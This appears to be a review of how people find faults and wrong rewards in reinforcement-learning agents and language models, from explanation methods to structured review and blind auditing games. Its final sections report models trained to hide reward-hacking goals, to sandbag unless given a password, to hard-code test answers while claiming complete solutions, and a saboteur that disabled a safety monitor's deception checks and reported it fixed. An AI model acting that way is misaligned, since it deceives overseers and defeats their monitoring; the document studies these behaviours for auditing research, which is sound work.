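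The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, whichever scenes people saw. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and combining it with the bars brought no significant overall gain. The combination may have helped with close decisions. When asked whether the Fast and Furious agent preferred speed or lane changes, 55% of people who had both were right, as were 44% of those who saw the bars with random scenes. Without the bars, 26% were right with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% with random videos. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between 55% and 44% could easily be due to chance.

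Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars, which displayed exactly the reward components people had to compare. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct, because the rewards alone were not enough. An agent trained with the ordinary rewards concentrates on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, even though each is worth less than a power pill or a ghost. A reviewer who read only the list of rewards could therefore misjudge the agent's aim.

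Reward decomposition has two practical limits. Developers have to build it into the agent before training, and the bars show the agent's estimates, which may be mistaken.

### Images that would change the agent's action

A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. For example, an image might show that the agent would have moved right instead of left if one of its enemies had been missing. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed a way to generate such images for Atari games:

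1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers. Training discourages it from keeping any information that would reveal the agent's choice of action.
2. A generator learns to rebuild the image from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to get the missing details from the probabilities.
3. To explain a choice, the program looks for an internal state z that is close to the agent's current state z₀ but makes a different action likely. It does this by minimising |z − z₀|² + log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the different action.
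4. The generator draws an image using the new action probabilities. The reviewer sees the original image, the new one and a third that highlights the differences.

The researchers tested the images with Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens from behind barriers. They trained one agent normally and hid the ship from another. The second agent needed much more training but eventually scored about as well as the first.

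Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then watched each agent play. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor. Participants said which agent they thought it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then examined ten explanations for each agent and noted which objects the agent seemed to focus on. After seeing a chart of their answers, they answered the first questions again.

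Half of the participants saw generated images. The other half saw *nearest-neighbour* images, which were real frames from 25 million steps of play. In each of these frames, the agent's internal state was similar to its state in the frame being explained, but it took a different action.

| | Generated images (30 people) | Nearest-neighbour images (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
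| Identified it afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Could not tell afterwards | 3% | 23% |
| Named the flaw before the explanations | 0% | 0% |
| Named it afterwards | 60% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. Someone guessing at random would identify both the agent and its flaw 12.5% of the time, so the nearest-neighbour group's 17% is close to chance.

The flawed agent's ship never moved in the generated images, which was a strong clue that its position made no difference to the agent. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, and in some of them the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. Both groups had a second chance to answer, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement with generated images. However, participants knew that one agent was flawed and had only four possible flaws to choose from, whereas a real reviewer would have to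 think of the possibilities.

### Counterfactuals for agents with different rewards

Supervisors can test an image meant to change the agent's action by giving it to the agent. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested the earlier method this way and found that its images produced the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases, with 17% and 18% for the two Space Invaders agents. The images could still reveal the blind spot because they left the irrelevant ship unchanged, but they were much less reliable for showing what would make the agent act differently.

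Huber and colleagues developed a method that works like programs that turn photographs of horses into zebras. One network redraws a scene so that the agent will take a chosen action. A second network checks whether the result looks real and whether it resembles scenes in which the agent takes that action. The first network must also be able to turn the new image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. When shown these images, the agent took the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases.

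The researchers then tested whether people could identify an agent's aim from the images. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One had the game's usual reward, which gives the most points for blue ghosts. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five scenes per agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. The analysis included 81 people.

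The average score was 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with images from the earlier method and 1.65 with images from the new one. The new method did significantly better than both alternatives, but the way the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated its benefit. Among others, they removed people who never looked at the counterfactuals, a rule that could not apply to the group that had none. All 30 people in that group stayed in the analysis, compared with 23 out of 30 in the group with the new images.

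Participants also chose which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game, but the counterfactuals made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn far more by eating blue ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that longer survival means a higher score. A reviewer can therefore understand an agent's aim and still misjudge how well the agent will achieve it.

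### What the agent expected to find

An agent with the right reward can fail because its surroundings have changed since training. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explain such failures by showing people the surroundings the agent expected.

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the situation that will follow an action, so that they can practise on its predictions. The researchers added a *reverse world model*, which takes an action and its result and predicts the situation before the action. The reviewer says what the agent should have done, the world model predicts the result of that action, and the reverse model then produces an image of how the world should have looked beforehand. The reverse model learns from the agent's own training experience in reverse order, so its images tend to resemble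 situations in which the agent took that action during training.

In the experiment, agents made coffee in a small grid world. The recipes used strange ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on common sense. Each agent had learned a recipe in one fixed layout, and the researchers then changed something in that layout. All 70 participants saw a video of the agent failing and four stills from the video. For 37 of them, each still came with an image of what the agent had expected. Participants explained the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

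| Change to the layout | Correct with the expected images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked access to an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The extra images did not slow people down. Both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per scenario.

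This is a large improvement, but the researchers designed the experiment to make the failures easy to isolate. They trained agents that could cope with only one layout, so finding the fault was like spotting the difference between two pictures. An agent trained in varied surroundings might not expect anything so specific. All the faults were in the environment, so the study did not test whether these images can reveal a wrong reward.

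### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. One method blurs each small area in turn and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. It is easy to read too much into the map, because it shows which areas affect the choice but not how. A brightly coloured ghost in a video game matters to the agent, but the agent could be chasing it or running away.

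A saliency map may not reflect the agent's reasoning at all. Olson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which some saliency methods produced the same maps after researchers randomised the network's parameters. They also cite a 2020 study of reinforcement-learning agents, which concluded that saliency maps alone can mislead people.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents playing Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Maps for agents with ordinary neural networks highlighted both paddles and the ball, as a reviewer would hope. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, the agents' performance fell to the level of random play, and they could not return the ball. The agents had relied on the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their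 own, but the maps did not reveal this.

### Policies built from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem with a different kind of agent, whose policy uses concepts that people can name. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size.
2. It calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, using fixed formulas.
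3. It applies a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to these values. A small neural network first learns how to act, and an algorithm then converts it into the tree.

A reviewer can follow the path through the tree for any decision. In a skiing game, the agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the ball and that paddle are almost always at the same height (their correlation was 0.996). Training gave the agent no reason to distinguish between them, just as training in CoinRun gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

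To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

The same approach uncovered a problem with the reward in Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. The agents stayed at the bottom and fought monkeys. With an additional reward for moving towards the joey, they completed the level.

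Delfosse and colleagues blame the original reward because, they say, punching monkeys earns more than climbing. Their scores make this less certain. Agents with the additional reward averaged 4,050 points in the game, compared with 2,777 for agents without it, although scores without it varied widely between runs. If the intended behaviour scores higher under the original reward, poor training is also to blame, as it was when the pit was worth 5 points.

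Named concepts make rewards easier to correct, but the correction can also be wrong. In the skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers added a reward for speed.

On nine Atari games, these agents did about as well as ordinary neural networks with the same amount of training. However, they got object positions from the game's memory, which is far more reliable than recognising objects in a camera image. Someone also has to choose the concepts, and those used here could not describe a maze. The researchers found the faults themselves, so it is unclear how well other reviewers could find faults using the trees.

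*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses named features to explain what a learned reward leaves uncertain. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry coffee by demonstrating the task several times, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

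The method calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations of an agent that either pursues or ignores that feature. If the variation is suspiciously wide, the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such explanations than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. This could catch a wrong reward before it causes harm, but only if the list of features includes the one that people neglected.

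### Guessing an agent's goal

Many studies test explanations by asking people to predict an agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such predictions may have little practical value when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. They suggest training several agents with different rewards and asking people which goal each one is pursuing. A reviewer looking for a wrong reward needs to answer a similar question.

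In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 100 people and four Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first agent earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill or blue ghost. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

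Participants saw a scene with one explanation and chose from the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar moment from training | A video of what the agent did after a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | A graph and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
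| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Only the videos helped people do better than guessing for every goal, but accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. People often mistook the goal of eating dots for the goal of eating pills and ghosts, understandably, since an agent hunting for pills eats many dots on the way.

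The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die. People identified that goal 50.5% of the time. Only this agent forecast negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

With next-action descriptions, people did best on the agent that was trying to survive, correctly identifying its goal 46.5% of the time. They also chose survival more often than any other goal, in 144 of 400 answers, so a preference for that answer may explain some of their success. Saliency maps misled people more consistently, with the most common answer wrong for all four goals. For example, when the agent was trying to die, people most often thought its goal was to eat dots.

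Several of the study's participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, so better instructions might raise these scores, particularly for the reward forecasts, which they rated as the hardest to understand. The study also had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the agents occasionally made mistakes, which would make their goals harder to recognise.

### Confidence and accuracy

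Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The next table combines those who were "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar moment from training | 68% | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% |

With saliency maps, people were confident in nearly half their answers, but those answers were no more accurate than chance. With next-action descriptions, the "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

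People also rated the next-action descriptions almost as helpful as the videos for understanding the goal (3.50 and 3.56 out of 5), despite the large difference in accuracy. This may be because a sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, even though it reveals little about the goal.

Other studies found similar gaps between people's self-reports and their performance. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders experiment called the explanations useful, including those shown nearest-neighbour images, who did not get better at identifying the flawed agent. In the highway task, Septon and colleagues' bars improved people's accuracy but not their confidence or satisfaction. Huber and colleagues found that people who saw images from the earlier counterfactual method were less satisfied than people who saw none, although they scored no worse.

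In the coffee experiment, people who saw the agent's expectations were more accurate and satisfied, and reported more trust. Trust in the explanations would be reasonable, but greater trust in the agent would be worrying because it had failed in every scenario.

Gyevnar and Towers conclude that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation, since self-reports measure only their opinions of it. A team choosing a review tool could likewise plant faults and measure what share of them its reviewers find with each tool.

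### Does it help to show the future?

The two explanations that did best in the goal-guessing study describe what happens over many steps, while the other two cover only the next action. This difference may explain the result, since a single action can serve several goals. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man moves left, away from a ghost and towards some dots and an energy pill. The move makes sense for an agent whose goal is to eat dots, hunt ghosts or survive, so even someone who interprets it perfectly has only a one in three chance of naming the right goal. The next few seconds might show the agent eating the pill and turning to chase the ghost, which would make its goal much clearer.

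The study cannot show that this is why the explanations worked, because they also differed in format (a video, a graph with text, a sentence and an image). The most successful was the video, which showed the agent playing, so people may have learned simply from watching more behaviour. The study did not compare it with an ordinary video of the same length. The reward forecasts also described the future, but they helped little except with the agent whose predicted rewards were negative.

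*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) offers a more direct comparison, using agents on the same simulated highway. Its videos show what happens after the agent's chosen action and what would have happened after its second choice. To produce the alternative, the program makes the agent take its second choice once, then lets it follow its policy for several more steps. A red rectangle shows where the car would have gone.

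In the first experiment, 115 people judged which reward components each agent prioritised. They were right 31% of the time with a summary alone, 42% with outcome videos, 45% with reward bars and 64% with both videos and bars. Videos and bars did not differ significantly, but the combination was significantly better than either. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation, with similar results: 40% for videos, 48% for bars and 63% for both. The combination was always shown last in that experiment, so practice may have helped. This does not apply to the first experiment, where each person saw only one kind.

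The videos and bars may work well together because a video shows where an action leads, while the bars show the reward the agent predicts from it. The combination also contains more information than either alone. In the second experiment it produced the most correct answers, but about half the participants ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing".

This experiment also does not establish whether showing the future is what helps people. Q-values are predictions of future reward, so both the bars and the videos describe the future, and no group saw an explanation of the next action alone. Olson and colleagues' images concerned only the next action, and they helped most people find a blind spot. Explaining the next action may be enough to reveal what an agent ignores, while its aim may become clear only over many steps. To test this, researchers could show people clips of one, ten and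 forty steps starting from the same moments, and ask some of them about the agent's aim and others about its blind spots.

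## Structured procedures for finding faults

A reviewer can miss a fault in an agent even when an explanation contains clear evidence of it. Reviewers have to decide where to start, what to compare and when to stop looking, and two who decide differently may reach different conclusions about the same agent. A review procedure makes some of these decisions in advance, which can help a reviewer use more of the information already on the screen.

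*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s into a structured procedure for finding faults in agents. In the Army's method, a leader asks soldiers after a training exercise what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how they could do better. Medical teams, transport services and firefighters have since adopted versions of it, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies found a moderate benefit. The Army's version is a group discussion, whereas in AAR/AI a single reviewer answers similar questions about an agent, guided by a facilitator.

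### Seven steps, applied to one decision

The researchers developed AAR/AI with Tug-of-War, the game they had built in StarCraft II. Two AI players fight along a top lane and a bottom lane, and each has a base at its end of both lanes. At decision points every 30 seconds, each player can buy buildings in one lane. Each round, the buildings produce troops that march towards the enemy base without further orders. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

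The agent under review plans two rounds ahead. For each purchase it considers, it predicts the opponent's purchase, the resulting troops and base health, and its own chance of winning. These predictions form a branching diagram called a search tree.

*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) describes an imaginary reviewer, Jane, investigating a defeat based on the agent's real behaviour. At decision point 11, the agent had predicted that the opponent would buy a single immortal, but the opponent bought nine marine units in the bottom lane. Jane reviews the agent's next decision. The table arranges her review into the seven steps of AAR/AI, with invented entries for steps 1, 2 and 7, which the scenario leaves out.

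| Step | Question | Jane's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | The facilitator explains the game and the review screens |
| 2. Explain the objective | What is the agent supposed to achieve? | It should win the game |
| 3. Review what should happen | What does the reviewer expect? | The agent will buy something in the bottom lane, to counter the marines and finish off a weak enemy base |
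| 4. Identify what happened | What did the agent do? | It bought troops in the top lane |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it do that? | Jane guesses that the agent is racing to win in the top lane before it loses in the bottom one. The search tree then shows a 98–99% chance of winning for most purchases, so she concludes that the agent underestimates the threat |
| 6. Record the lesson | Would the reviewer let the agent make this decision? What should change? | The agent needs more training in situations where it is strong in one lane and slightly behind in the other |
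| 7. Sum up | What went well, what went badly, and what should change next time? | Jane compares her notes on all the decisions she has reviewed |

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. Step 3 comes before the replay because someone who has already seen the agent buy troops in the top lane can easily think of a justification for it. Jane, however, has a written expectation that the purchase contradicts.

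In an early trial, Dodge and colleagues guided 11 students through AAR/AI on every third decision of a game. The students knew strategy games but had not studied AI. Only one said the procedure did not help, explaining that experience with such games was already enough. Another said it "directed me towards what I should be paying attention to". The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students found more faults than they would have without the procedure.

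### The same explanations, with and without the procedure

Khanna and colleagues tested this in a 2022 experiment with 65 players who had no AI training. A coin flip assigned 33 of them to AAR/AI and 32 to a simpler review. Both groups watched the same game and saw the same search trees, which contained ten faults.

The two-hour sessions began with a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers told participants that the agent would lose and that their task was to find "problems" in its play, but did not define a problem. Participants then spent 10 to 40 minutes on each of two decisions, which contained five faults each.

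Half of the faults were wrong predictions about the next situation. For example, the agent predicted 21 marines in a lane where it could have at most four. The other half were wrong estimates of who would win. In one of these, the agent predicted that its own base would be destroyed, which ends the game, and still predicted that it would win.

Each fault was worth two points, one for marking its location in the tree and one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. A participant's recall was their points divided by the 20 available, and their precision was the same points divided by twice the number of reports they made.

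| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, wrong predictions of the next situation | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, wrong estimates of who would win | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision, all ten faults | 0.179 | 0.116 |

A recall of 0.233 is equivalent to locating and fully describing 2.3 of the ten faults, compared with 0.8 in the other group. Precision also improved, though the evidence for this is much weaker (p = 0.046, compared with p < 0.0001 for recall). The precision figures slightly understate how accurate both groups were, because a second correct report of the same fault received no credit.

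For each of the ten faults, more people found it with AAR/AI than without. Khanna and colleagues write that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability. If 10% of the comparison group found a fault, an odds ratio of 5.9 would mean that about 40% of the AAR/AI group found it, which is four times the share.

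### Which part of the procedure helped?

Both groups had the tutorial, and both wrote down what they expected the agent to do before they watched it. The experiment therefore did not measure the value of the first three steps. The differences came later:

| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions after the replay | What did the agent do, why, and what would you change? | What did the agent do? |
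| Questions about each problem | What is it, why did it happen, and what would you change? | What is it? |
| Labels | Participants could name each problem in their own words | None |
| Order of work | Participants had to finish one row of the tree before starting another | Participants could move between rows freely |

The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the benefit could come from looking for longer. Working row by row may also have made people check predictions they would otherwise have skipped, or the extra questions may have made them think harder about what they saw. To separate these effects, researchers would have to add one part of the procedure at a time and keep the time spent equal. The groups reported similar workloads, which suggests the extra work did not feel burdensome, but 14 people did not complete the workload questionnaire.

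Participants tended to score higher if they used labels that named a concept from the game or from AI ("bad prediction"), or that pointed to a mistake in arithmetic. For example, one person used the label "number" where the marines added up to nine but only six appeared on the map. The correlations with total score were between 0.45 and 0.54. They do not show that labels help, since people who understand the agent better may both write better labels and find more faults.

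Even with AAR/AI, people missed most of the faults, and most of their reports earned no points. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour limit probably contributed to the low scores. The researchers had also exaggerated nine of the ten faults, which made them easier to see than real ones. In the tenth, three of the agent's predictions should have shown the same troops in the top lane, because both players made the same choices there in all three, but one prediction had one marine fewer. Nobody in the comparison group found this fault.

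All ten faults were in the agent's predictions. Its reward was for winning, which is what the designers wanted, so participants could find the faults by comparing the search tree with the rules of the game. That comparison would not have worked for the boat in CoastRunners, which could have correctly predicted that circling would earn points.

AAR/AI might still help with a wrong reward. A reviewer who wrote at step 3 that the boat should continue along the course would see the contradiction as soon as it turned into the lagoon. Step 2 would need more care, because if the facilitator said that the boat's objective was to win the race, the reviewer would learn what the designers wanted but not what the agent was rewarded for. Telling the reviewer both would make diagnosis much easier, but the experiment did not test this.

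### Choosing which decisions to review

Khanna and colleagues chose two decisions that they knew contained faults. In practice, a reviewer has to find such decisions in a long game. Tabatabai and colleagues therefore extended AAR/AI to three levels:

- **The whole game.** The reviewer studies charts of base health, troop numbers and the agent's estimated chances of winning, and writes down which moments deserve attention.
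- **The decision.** The reviewer predicts what the agent will do at one of these moments, watches the replay and describes what happened.
- **The explanation.** The reviewer opens the search tree and looks for the cause.

Jane found decision point 11 by working back from decision point 13, when the health of the agent's bottom base suddenly began to fall. The enemy had started building up troops in that lane two rounds earlier. She later noticed that the agent's estimated chances of winning also began to swing wildly at decision point 13. In the search tree there, two purchases differed by only one marine, the weakest unit in the game, but the agent estimated a 98.7% chance of winning with one and 0.5% with the other. The scenario shows how the levels can be used together, but the researchers did not test whether real users would find the same faults.

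Real reviewers used similar clues in a case study by Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*. Three developers and two designers of the Tug-of-War agent examined its search trees together for about four hours, starting with 13 games that the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They learned more from decisions just before that estimate dropped suddenly, and from decisions where it varied sharply between purchases.

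The group found several kinds of impossible prediction. In one, a badly damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow. In another, the enemy had two immortals but no building that could produce them. The agent also planned beyond the end of the game. It predicted that its base would have almost no health left at decision point 26, then simulated a further round and assigned itself a chance of winning. This could make a losing purchase look better than a safer one.

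These reviewers had built the agent, so other people might need much longer. Their way of choosing decisions can also miss faults. An agent that is confidently wrong throughout a game produces no sudden drop, and starting with lost games works only if bad runs get low scores. They do in Tug-of-War, where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but not in the boat race.

### Turning a fault into a rule

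Once reviewers can describe a fault precisely, they can use a program to search for every instance of it. The five reviewers wrote a script to find predictions in which a base regained health and ran it on six lost games. In four of them, the agent had made this mistake at the decision point just before it lost.

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, developed this idea into a general method. They adapted it from CheckList, a method for testing language software in which a tester writes a general rule and a program turns it into many test cases. In their version, the reviewer writes a condition that the agent's predictions should never, or almost never, meet. For base health, the condition is

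predicted health after the round − health before the round > 5,

where a full base has 2,000 points of health. The program searches every saved tree for predictions that meet the condition, counts them at each decision point and highlights them for the reviewer. It supports three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | What it checks | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| State | One predicted situation | Immortals appear although no building can produce them |
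| Transition | A situation and the one predicted to follow it | A base regains health |
| Symmetry | Predictions for a situation and its mirror image | Swapping the two lanes changes the agent's predictions by more than a swap |

The developers applied such rules to a single lost game with 103,520 predicted transitions. The enemy's top base regained health in 26,540 of them, about a quarter. A rule about immortals without a building found 663 violations, while the same rule for banelings found two. The developers suggest that the agent had more experience with banelings, which are cheaper. Such counts help them decide what further training the agent needs.

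The same agent won 80–90% of its games against other agents, so an agent can play well despite making a very large number of impossible predictions. However, the counts do not measure how much harm these mistakes do, since many may occur in branches that do not affect the agent's choice.

Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning then tried the method. They had not seen the game before. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules, 126 in total. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the rules of the game and that another 12 described something suspicious enough to investigate. The other 16 rested on false assumptions, and one mistaken rule could produce thousands of false alarms. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than adapted from the examples the students had received.

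The students wrote very different sets of rules. One wrote 41 usable rules, mostly to check that numbers stayed within their permitted range. Another wrote only 13, but they covered 10 of the 15 types of violation the researchers identified. A team could make use of these differences by asking several people to write rules independently. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people find more faults by writing rules than by reading trees.

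CheckList needs records that people can interpret, so it works for an agent that predicts numbers of marines but not for one that plans using internal values with no known meaning. Lam and colleagues also use it to test predictions, so their version would miss a wrong reward. A reviewer could apply the same idea to behaviour instead. In the boat race, a rule could flag any run in which the score kept rising while the boat made no progress around the course.

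### Blind audits of language models

A language model's aims are harder to check than predictions about Tug-of-War, because the game's rules determine which predictions are possible, while no rules specify what a language model might have learned to pursue. Researchers can still test reviewers by planting an aim in a model. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and people who do not know what it is try to find it.

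In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This experiment is closer to the problem of a wrong reward than the Tug-of-War experiment is, because the planted fault was in the model's objective.

Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

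Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers therefore had AI agents repeat the audit. The agents' success depended on tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and searching its training data. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

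Human auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect models that hide their abilities by performing badly in tests. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which the team had added to mislead the auditors.

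The auditing team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones, which gives a recall of 50% and a precision of 25%.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it was less reliable for identifying them. It helped the team find the one it had missed, but the harmless models sometimes improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

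Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a more successful audit at Anthropic. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that it was working again.

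An automated auditor tested all five models with about 700 starting instructions. It then scored each model for various kinds of misbehaviour and wrote a summary. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

The scores and summaries alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor had almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these cases did not stand out in the averages because all five models misbehaved in many minor ways. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the auditor had rated as bizarre.

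The two audits unsurprisingly had different results. The saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes stated their goal outright, whereas Taylor and colleagues' first team was trying to fool the auditors. Even an audit that catches obvious sabotage may miss behaviour that its test conversations do not trigger.

### Giving AI auditors a procedure

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In one behaviour, a familiar reward hack, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that gives the expected answers to the tests and presenting it as a complete solution. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

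An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus the option to make the model continue a piece of text | About 35% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many varied texts for it to continue | 58.0% |

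The last two rows involve the same kind of access to the model. When the agent had to decide for itself whether to use text continuation, it never did so in two-thirds of the audits. The second model ran the text continuations for the agent and returned all the results. As in the Tug-of-War experiment, organising part of the search seems to have helped, although the second model also gave the agent more evidence.

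Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One tool breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. When the agent audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the patterns seemed connected to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked how the model handled tests. In another model, the patterns seemed connected to AI regulation. The agent followed this up and found the hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool.

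### False alarms and planted behaviours

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rate resembles recall and does not measure precision. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that produced many false positives. A blind auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary model with no planted behaviour, whose instructions forbade it to deny having a goal. The auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that nothing was hidden. It usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. With two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time. Including harmless models in an audit, as Taylor and Treutlein did, exposes this kind of mistake.

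Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers plant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps in these games would help with natural behaviours. In AuditBench, for example, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits across its tools when the models had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but in 22.2% when the models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On those harder models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

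## When the reviewer's approval is the reward

The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had learned to do this from people's ratings. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method, which the company developed with DeepMind's safety team. Occasionally, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the intended behaviour. A program infers a reward function that would explain these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The person then compares new clips, selected where the program's predictions of the better clip are least certain.

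The method can save a lot of work. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand and got a less elegant backflip.

The method rewarded the hand for an illusion that worked from one camera angle, and more ratings of the same view would only have reinforced it. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would presumably have worked too, because it would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

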